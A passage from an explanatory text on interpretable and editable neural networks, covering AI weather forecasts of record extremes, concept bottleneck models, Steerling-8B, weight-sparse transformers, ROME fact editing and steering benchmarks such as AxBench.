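Record-breaking weather is a harder test of transfer because it lies outside the range of past weather at that place and time of year. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases from 2020 that broke the records of 1979 to 2017. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for many.

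When all weather was included, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the IFS, at most lead times. For record-breaking weather, HRES was almost always more accurate than GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

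Part of the difference comes from the method of scoring. If a test includes only cases where a record occurred, a model that predicts too many records pays nothing for its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew this and added tests that count them, which HRES also won. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, then compared several scores on the same forecasts for 2022. Take a place where the record is 40°C:

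| Forecast | Observed | Penalty when only observed records count | Penalty with a threshold-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39°C | 41°C | 4 | 1 |
| 41°C | 39°C | none | 3 |

The first score penalizes only missed records, and the second penalizes false alarms three times as much as misses. HRES tended to do better on the first kind of score, and learned models generally did better on the weighted ones. Learned models mostly missed records, while HRES mostly gave false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that the difference came mostly from how far off the forecast values were, and less from how well the models could tell risky situations from safe ones.

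This fits the storm example. A network trained on squared error predicts an average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely a record even when a record is quite likely. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore compared learned ensembles with physical ones. They tested two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, on heat over land in 2022. They also tested a statistically corrected IFS ensemble, since weather services usually correct their ensembles this way before using them.

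| Ensemble | Improvement over the IFS in predicting whether a record occurs, three days ahead | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast version | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover lead times of up to five days. The IFS members were too similar, and records occurred 48% more often than their probabilities implied. For WeatherNext 2, the predicted and actual numbers of records nearly matched. So the changed objective improved forecasts of both extreme heat and ordinary temperatures. The statistical correction removed most of the complete misses without changing the physics, but records then occurred 28% less often than the corrected probabilities implied.

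These results answer the objection for heat in one year. They don't cover cold, wind or the strength of tropical cyclones, which AIFS still underestimates. Also, unlike a limit on rain, good performance on record-breaking weather can only be measured on past cases.

### Warmer climates

A climate model has to work in conditions nobody has observed, so developers can't check it against the outcome or add the missing examples. Physical models have an advantage because the equations of motion hold at any temperature, though the models' tuned parts may not. Saravanan points out that tuning reduces errors for present and past climates, and two sets of coefficients that fit these equally well may predict different amounts of warming. In the cloud example, the two errors cancel only as long as cover and brightness keep their present values.

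NeuralGCM's physical core gives it limited help in simulating a warmer climate. Kochkov and colleagues ran the model with sea surface temperatures raised uniformly above today's. Its response to 1 or 2°C of warming was plausible, but its response to 4°C differed from what would be expected from physical models. The solver's equations still applied, but the neural network had been trained on the recent climate.

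## Neural networks built to be readable

NeuralGCM combines an unreadable network with readable equations. Other researchers have tried to make the network itself readable by restricting it during training. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the network must first predict quantities that people have named, then predict the answer from them. In a *weight-sparse* network, most connections between units are missing, so that people can trace the rest. Both designs are meant to satisfy premise 1, that each part has a known role, while keeping a network's ability to learn from images and text.

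### Knees and birds

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify birds in photographs. They resized one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match labels that people had supplied. The rest of the network saw only those values:

image → concepts → answer

The 36,369 X-rays were labelled with ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The 11,788 photographs showed 200 species and were labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is red.

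The researchers trained the two halves in three ways. In the *independent* version, each half learned separately from the true concept labels. In the *sequential* version, the second half learned from the first half's predictions. In the *joint* version, both halves learned together by minimizing

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

The smaller λ is, the freer the network is to bend the concepts towards whatever helps with the answer.

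| Model | Knee grade: typical error (scale 0 to 3) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

For knee grading, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data. For bird identification, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. The results probably differ because the knee grade is largely a summary of the ten concepts, while the 112 bird attributes leave out some of what distinguishes the 200 species.

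Koh and colleagues also tested whether they could find the concepts in a standard network trained without a bottleneck. They trained probes, small classifiers that each predict one concept from the network's internal activity. The probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe wouldn't show how to change one concept inside the network without changing others.

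### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact in the image, she can overwrite that value and let the second half of the model recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The bird results are optimistic because Koh and colleagues assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute.

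How much corrections helped depended on how the model was trained. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten knee concepts had their true values, because its second half had learned from true values. A joint model with a very small λ became slightly less accurate when it received the true values, which suggests that its units no longer represented the concepts they were labeled with. The second half of the knee model was a small neural network. Unexpectedly, corrections helped less when the researchers replaced it with a weighted sum, which is easier to read, and they couldn't explain why.

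Such a correction fixes one prediction but doesn't change the model, so the model will probably make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray. A user can see whether an error lies in the concepts or in the step from concepts to answer, which supports part of premise 2. But the part of the model that turns pixels into concepts is still an opaque network, and fixing it requires retraining.

The named concepts did help with transfer in one artificial test. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the network saw each attribute against many backgrounds in training. The researchers caution that other concepts or other changes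 might not give this advantage.

### Leakage

Correcting a unit's value makes sense only if the value carries the information in its label and nothing else. Researchers call any extra information *leakage*. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the network gives "red wing" a probability of 0.90 for one and 0.97 for the other (invented values). The second half of the network can learn to tell the species apart by this difference, which has nothing to do with whether the wing is red. If a user then corrects both values to 1, she removes information the model was using.

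Margeloiu and colleagues studied the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using the same knee and bird data as Koh and colleagues. They found leakage in jointly trained models, according to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). This is expected, because joint training rewards the network for passing on any useful information.

Mahinpei and colleagues then showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage also occurs when the concept half is trained alone. In one experiment, the concepts were whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5, and the predicted probabilities helped a second model with a task for which these concepts were irrelevant. This happens because each probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so a few probabilities together describe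 roughly where the image lies among the others.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage between concepts, where the unit for one concept carries information about another, from leakage about the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helped it predict "male". Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is easy to miss. The same paper proposes a score based on the concepts that are least related to the answer. If the model's values for these concepts predict the answer better than the concepts' true labels do, the values must contain extra information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure this information more directly, but have tested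 their method mainly on synthetic data.

Closing the leaks can reduce accuracy. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a strict bottleneck may throw away information that the list of concepts doesn't cover. Designers can add a side channel to carry the missing information around the bottleneck. But then, as Koh and colleagues had already noted, a user can no longer change one concept cleanly, because the side channel may contain the same concept. So a designer with an incomplete list has to give up either some accuracy or some of the separability in premise 3.

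### A language model with a concept layer

No short list of attributes covers everything a language model writes about, so Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used a very long list and a side channel. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, has about eight billion parameters. They first built an automatic annotator and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 33,000 concepts.

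Just before it chooses a token, the model splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u comes from about three times as many unnamed concepts that the network found for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The final step is linear, so the score of every possible token is a sum of three contributions. Suppose that for one token they are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 (invented values). The concepts then account for

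(1.2 + 0.9) / (1.2 + 0.9 + 0.3) = 87.5%

of the score. Madsen and colleagues measured an average of 87.6% before they trained the model to follow instructions. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, and in the example the named ones supply only half the score. The sum is also exact by definition, because ε absorbs whatever the concepts miss, so it would be exact even for badly chosen concepts. To make the network rely on its concepts, the developers randomly switched off ε during training. They also tried removing it altogether, but the model lost so much capability that they kept it.

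Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while the six open models of similar size in the developers' comparison averaged 57.8%. The gap was larger after instruction training, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on a partly different set of tests and five other models averaged 45.4%. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the concept layer may not account for the whole gap.

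For a cleaner comparison, the developers trained small models with and without the layer. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with model size. However, the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the smallest models with the layer at a disadvantage and makes improvement with size look steeper than it is. It is therefore still uncertain how much the layer reduces the performance of an eight-billion-parameter model.

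### Controlling its output

Each named concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal state, and adding this direction should push the text towards the concept. This is a form of steering, which people also use on ordinary language models. Madsen and colleagues tried it on 72 concepts and had another language model rate, from 0 to 2, how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was.

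| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First version, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First version, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the first version, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the developers steered toward them. They reasoned that training had not included such interventions, so they trained the network to respond to them. Steering then scored about as well overall as a plain prompt, which needs no concept layer, had on the first version. The concept was stronger, but the text was worse. Knowing which direction stood for which concept was not enough to control the output without separate training.

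The readable final step did make one repair easy. At first, the developers suppressed a concept by subtracting its contribution from every token's score. This raised the scores of tokens for which the contribution was negative. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing", for example, made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The developers could see the fault in the arithmetic and fixed it by subtracting only the positive contributions.

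Steerling's developers fixed its larger faults without using its concepts, much as the developers of an opaque model would have. During the main training run, the model's score on a general knowledge test peaked about halfway through and then fell, and the model was poor at mathematics and programming. The developers traced the first problem to a training schedule that hid too many words from the network, and the second to a lack of suitable data. After they changed the schedule and the data, the knowledge score rose from 29.8% to 46.4%, and the score on school mathematics problems rose from 14.0% to 44.4%.

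### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, without choosing any concepts in advance. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the number kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each unit can exchange information with only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

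They looked for the *circuit*, the set of connected units that does the work, behind each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model has to decide whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The procedure had four steps:

1. Attach a switch to every unit. A unit that is switched off stays at its average value over the training data.
2. Let an algorithm search for the smallest set of units that still does the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
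3. Count the connections between these units.
4. As a check, switch off only these units and leave the rest of the network running. Performance on the task should collapse, and it did.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, *dense* model that predicted code equally well. Making a model sparser at a fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

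The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

### A fault that the circuit predicted

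Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. After some simplification by hand, it has 7 units and 4 connections. One part detects opening brackets, a second averages this signal over all the text so far, and a third compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15 (invented values). After ten tokens, a simple list and a nested one give

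1/10 = 0.10 and 2/10 = 0.20

so the threshold separates them. But after 20 tokens the nested list gives 2/20 = 0.10, the same as the short simple list. Gao and colleagues inferred from the circuit that long nested lists would fool the model, and they did. The same trick worked on dense models of similar ability.

This is unusually good evidence for premise 2, because the researchers used the parts to predict a fault, not just to explain one they had already seen. Repairing the fault would be harder than finding it. In the example, a threshold of 0.08 would correctly classify the nested list of 20 tokens but mistake the simple list of ten tokens for a nested one. No single threshold works for every length, so a repair would have to replace the average with something closer to a count.

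The researchers studied only three circuits this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The circuits also connect to the rest of the network. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, of which the circuit uses nine. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and components that the simplified description leaves out add another 1,217. Editing one of these units might therefore change behaviour elsewhere. Gao and colleagues also found that only some units have a single meaning across all the training data, and they warn that freezing units at their averages is not a complete test of a circuit.

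Later work has examined individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Other researchers use sparse models as test cases. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes training small models at several levels of sparsity, partly because their circuits are easier to extract and compare. It treats sparsity as one factor that may affect what researchers conclude about a circuit.

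### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, but a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for solid blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, roughly 16 times the 60 trillion or so that the general-purpose circuits perform. The method is also hard to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the ability of the best dense ones.

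One of the researchers later called the estimate quite pessimistic in an online discussion. He wrote that the team had focused on making the method work at all and had not tried hard to make it efficient. He still thought sparse training was unlikely ever to catch up, but he argued that a readable model 100 times behind the frontier, which he equated with one generation of GPT models, would be very valuable for developing a theory of how such systems work.

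The researchers also tried using a sparse model to change an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense model, with *bridges* that translate between the internal states of the two. They then changed a unit in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark from double to single, and translated the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a unit that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are only two small tests, but they suggest that a readable model might be useful even if nobody deploys it.

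### Build or mend?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether to build readable neural networks from the start or try to fix opaque ones. Those who favor readable networks compare them to cars and opaque ones to elephants. If a car doesn't run, a mechanic can put in working parts and end up with a safe vehicle. An elephant already moves, but it is hard to make it as safe as a car. They therefore argue for building readable systems from the start, provided that people can understand neural networks well enough and can make readable systems that compete with opaque ones.

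Wentworth, whose essay on gears-level models supplied part of the case for understandable parts, replied that nobody yet knows how to build the car, or even understands the chemistry of its engine. On this view, researchers will find out by taking trained networks apart. Others objected that fixing a system may require much less understanding than building one. For example, telling whether a model is deceiving its users may not require knowing what every part does.

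The argument for building readable networks depends on their being competitive. The knee model was, but Steerling-8B trails most of the models in its developers' comparison, and weight-sparse transformers are far behind. Readable language models are therefore not yet competitive, though this doesn't show that they can't be.

Wentworth also has a more basic objection to training networks to be readable. He thinks the world has its own divisions, and a designer who picks a structure without first discovering them is like someone drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. If the structure is wrong, small adjustments won't fix it, because a failed attempt shows only that the guess was wrong, not what the right structure is. His example is random forests, which consist of readable decision trees but are about as hard to interpret as neural networks.

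One developer's experience with a language model for DNA fits this objection. He designed the network to be readable and hoped to find one unit for each of two well-known DNA patterns, both 22 base pairs long. Instead, he found a group of units that each responded to a single position within the patterns. The model handled the patterns well but didn't divide them up as a biologist would.

The sparse-circuit researcher answered that a designer doesn't need to get everything right at once. Sparse autoencoders re-describe a network's activity on the crude guess that only a few features should be active at a time. Their features are imperfect, but he considers them closer to the right concepts than individual units are. Requiring the connections to be sparse as well is another crude guess, and it made huge, tangled circuits simple enough for people to draw. He argued that neither step should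 have helped if progress were impossible without the right concepts.

Another participant in the discussion suggested judging such guesses by their effect on performance. A restriction should reduce performance only where it conflicts with the structure the network needs, and a correct one might even improve it. By this standard, the ten knee concepts were a good choice, since the network became slightly more accurate and needed less data. The bird attributes were a partial success, and weight sparsity, although it produces readable circuits, is at best a very rough approximation of that structure. Radiologists had worked out the knee concepts long before anyone trained a network on them, but nobody has a comparable list for everything a language model has to represent.

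## Editing and steering trained language models

Because ordinary language models are far more capable than interpretable ones, many researchers start with a trained model and try to understand only the part they want to change. If this partial understanding were enough, the owner of an opaque model could find and repair a fault without understanding the rest. Researchers have tried this by *editing* a model's weights to replace a fact, and by *steering*, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs but leaves the weights alone.

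### Tracing a fact

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the part of the network that supplies the city. For every token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, and each layer adds two contributions to it:

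new state = old state + attention + feed-forward

Attention copies in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part processes one token at a time.

Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the network three times:

1. In the normal run, the researchers record every internal state.
2. In the noisy run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the network usually fails to produce "Seattle".
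3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one internal state to its recorded value.

The effect of a state is the rise in the probability of the right answer from the second run to the third. In an invented example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.05 in the noisy run and 0.35 after the researchers restore one state, so the effect of that state is 0.30.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts mattered far more than attention at this token. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the network reaches the end of the subject's name.

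### Rewriting it

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a memory. The matrix receives a list of numbers k, the key, which identifies the subject. It returns Wk, which carries facts about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes the matrix so that the key k* returns a new value v*:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

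The first bracket is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The rest applies this difference fully to k* and as little as possible to the keys that occur in ordinary text. C is a summary of those ordinary keys, computed from a sample of Wikipedia.

In an invented example that leaves C out of the formula, a memory has two weights, (1, 2). The key (1, 0) returns 1, and the editor wants it to return 5, so the formula changes the weights to (5, 2). The key (0, 1) still returns 2, but the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the edited key, now returns 4.6 instead of 2.2. The formula guarantees the matrix's output for the edited key but also changes the output for similar keys.

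ROME finds v* by searching for a value that makes the network predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Researchers use their understanding of the network to choose the place and form of the edit, but they fit its content instead of writing it by hand.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built. The first column below shows how often the false answer became more probable than the true one for the edited statement, and the second shows the same for rephrasings of it. The last column shows how often the true answer stayed more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

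| GPT-2 XL | Edited statement | Rephrased | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on the new statement, either also changed the model's answers about other subjects or failed to carry over to new wordings. ROME mostly avoided both problems, but it edits one fact at a time and only in one direction. A model edited to put the Space Needle in Paris needs a second edit before it names the Space Needle as a landmark of Paris.

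### Does the location matter?

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best, on average, in the same middle layers where tracing effects were large. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at several layers.

For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability when it edited layer 6. Facts with stronger tracing effects at layer 6 tended to be slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

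These percentages probably make the choice of layer look more important than it is. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from failures there. But if an edit works at almost any layer, tracing the fact before editing gains little.

Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer when noise had been added to the subject. They also tried other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Because every layer adds to the same running state, a strong enough contribution from one layer can override the others.

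They don't dismiss tracing, which helped identify the last token of the subject as a good position for an edit and may still correctly describe where the information travels. Their tests covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

Later results mostly agree. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes using three wordings to trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The method pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts have the same best layer for editing, which would explain how one default layer can work for facts that tracing locates in other layers.

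Evidence from other kinds of models also supports tracing. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers with larger average tracing effects also gave better edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. It found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of one model, but only 0.33 in another. Such comparisons can help an editor choose a default layer, but they don't show that tracing a particular fact identifies where to change it.

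Changing a model's behaviour by editing one place in the network is not good evidence that the behaviour is located there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given place in a network. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen places could change the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

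### What happens after many edits

Keeping a model up to date would take thousands of edits, and their side effects accumulate. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 1,000 ROME edits one after another. New edits kept succeeding at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, facts about similar subjects and skill at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model useless. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

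A flaw in the software caused part of this problem. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that a revised version of the software preserved the model's general abilities over long sequences of edits. But *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a revised version still failed on newer models.

Researchers have also questioned the usual tests, which often supplied the correct beginning of the answer and ignored anything the model wrote beyond the expected length. When one edited model had to answer freely who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, it wrote Röntgen's name over and over. On questions that the unedited Llama-2 had answered wrongly, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. For single edits, ROME and a fine-tuning method were about equally good on two of the three models, and ROME was better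 on the third.

After 1,000 successive edits, no method in the comparison had both added the new facts and preserved the old ones. Models edited with ROME or its successor MEMIT, which spreads changes over several layers, answered almost none of the edited questions correctly. The model edited by fine-tuning answered 40.5% of them correctly, but it scored only about 9% on unrelated questions, whose answers should not have changed.

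Newer methods keep working through many more edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, noticed that MEMIT worked for 10,000 facts inserted together but failed after about 2,000 inserted one by one. In the second case, each edit protects the original knowledge but not the earlier edits. Their method keeps a running summary of all the edited keys and uses it after each new fact to calculate the matrix that one joint edit would have produced. They prove an upper limit on the size of the weights that doesn't rise with the number of edits, whereas the limit for the old procedure rises in proportion to that number.

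*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) likewise reports a method that preserved general knowledge, mathematics and coding better than its rivals over 10,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes tests of up to 20,000 edits in which early edits made later ones more reliable. So the collapse was not inevitable. It is less clear how useful the surviving edits are, because success on CounterFact depends heavily on how answers are scored. Yang and colleagues found that the average success rate for single edits on CounterFact fell from 97% to 56% when the models had to answer freely.

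As with the refit of the density functional DCH-D4, Liu and colleagues could calculate the best solution without knowing what the individual numbers mean. But the algebra guarantees only what the matrix returns for given keys, and the text the model writes also depends on all the later layers.

### Steering with directions

Steering changes the internal state h instead of the weights:

h′ = h + αw

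Here w is a direction that represents a concept, and α sets the strength. The simplest way to find w is to average the internal states over texts that contain the concept, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first.

That requires someone to choose the concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions without labels. It is a small network trained on the internal states of a larger one, and it has two steps. The encoder turns a state into a very long list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the state by multiplying each feature by its own direction and adding the results. Training minimizes

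rebuilding error + λ × number of active features

where λ controls how strongly the second term counts. One such autoencoder for Google's model Gemma 2 has about 131,000 features, of which only about ten are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, and usually have another language model suggest labels by looking at the texts that activate it.

To steer, they can *clamp* a feature, which means holding it at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the procedure, which comes from researchers at Anthropic. The program changes the feature, rebuilds the state, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. If the feature's value was z and the new value is α, everything else cancels and the result is

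h′ = h + (α − z)w

so clamping also just adds a direction.

In the best-known demonstration of steering, from 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when a text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to a high value, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and even described itself as the bridge. This showed that a feature found without labels can control what a model writes about. But it was one striking example, and a user can more easily get a model to talk about a bridge by asking it to.

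### Comparing steering with simply asking

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison systematically in *AxBench*. They tested steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with two billion and nine billion parameters. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. Methods that needed training data got 144 examples per concept, written partly by another language model.

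The steered model then answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Five instructions served to choose the best strength and the other five to test it. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2, for example, give

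3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5

and a rating of 0 on anything makes the whole score 0. A model that includes the bridge but ignores the question therefore gets nothing.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained change to internal states) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (trained additions to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
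| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The figures are averages over the two layers. A prompt did best overall, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model. Sparse autoencoders came last in this table, even though the concepts came from their own labels. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was the only single-direction method that came close to fine-tuning, and it learned its direction partly by training on the desired outputs. Strengthening any of the directions made the answers follow the instructions less well.

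Prompting has an advantage here because Gemma's developers had trained the model to follow instructions. This is a point in favour of fitting for someone who needs a property, since the most effective control came from training on examples and can be used without knowledge of the model's internals. Wu and colleagues note that users can get around both prompts and fine-tuning with cleverly written requests, which is one reason to want a control inside the network. But their scores measure how well a method adds a concept, not how well it resists such requests.

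### Has the ranking changed?

Poor labels may explain part of the autoencoders' low scores. Wu and colleagues say that the labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. They also mention a study in which sparse autoencoders worked best for the narrower task of stopping a model from using regular expressions in code.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested better labels on the larger Gemma model. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the others. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's AxBench score and matched it on several forums. It was nearly as good as prompting at including the concept.

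Prompting still ranks first overall. Jørgensen and Hansen also used only the features that best matched a tag, whereas AxBench sampled from the whole list, and prompting scored higher on their simpler topics too. Their result shows that some features steer well, but not that users can expect to find one for any property they want. They call steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products. Steering didn't clearly beat a plain prompt in Steerling-8B either.

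### Reading a concept and controlling it

AxBench also measured how well each method could detect a concept in a text. Probes were among the best, with an AUC of 0.94. When Wu and colleagues used the same directions for steering, they scored only 0.10, below the sparse autoencoders. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection AUC from 0.70 to 0.92 but made steering slightly worse.

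Jørgensen and Hansen mention one reason, which is that a good detector doesn't have to point in the direction of the concept itself. Suppose one unit in a network carries the concept plus some unrelated signal, and a second unit carries only the unrelated signal:

unit 1 = concept + other
unit 2 = other

The best detector subtracts the second unit from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). The concept affects only the first unit, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Steering with the detector's direction also changes the second unit, which affects something unrelated to the concept.

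This is why they steer with the decoder's directions, which describe how each feature contributes to the state. They were surprised that features chosen only by how well they matched the tags also steered well, and that an extra check on each feature's effect on the output helped only a little. So a feature that is useful for reading a model can also be useful for controlling it, but a researcher has to test whether it is.

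In an additive model, such as the one for pneumonia, researchers can tell how an edit changes a prediction without such a test, because only a fixed conversion to a probability follows the sum. In a transformer, later layers process every change and can amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. A researcher can correctly identify where a network represents a fact and still not know what changing that representation will do. Premise 2 therefore requires more than a correct location, and premise 3 fails when many facts share one matrix, as in the example with overlapping keys.

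### Immature tools?

Many researchers accept these results but blame the present methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats the shortcomings as problems for further research. David Bau, who helped develop ROME, and Atticus Geiger, who helped build AxBench, both contributed to the paper.

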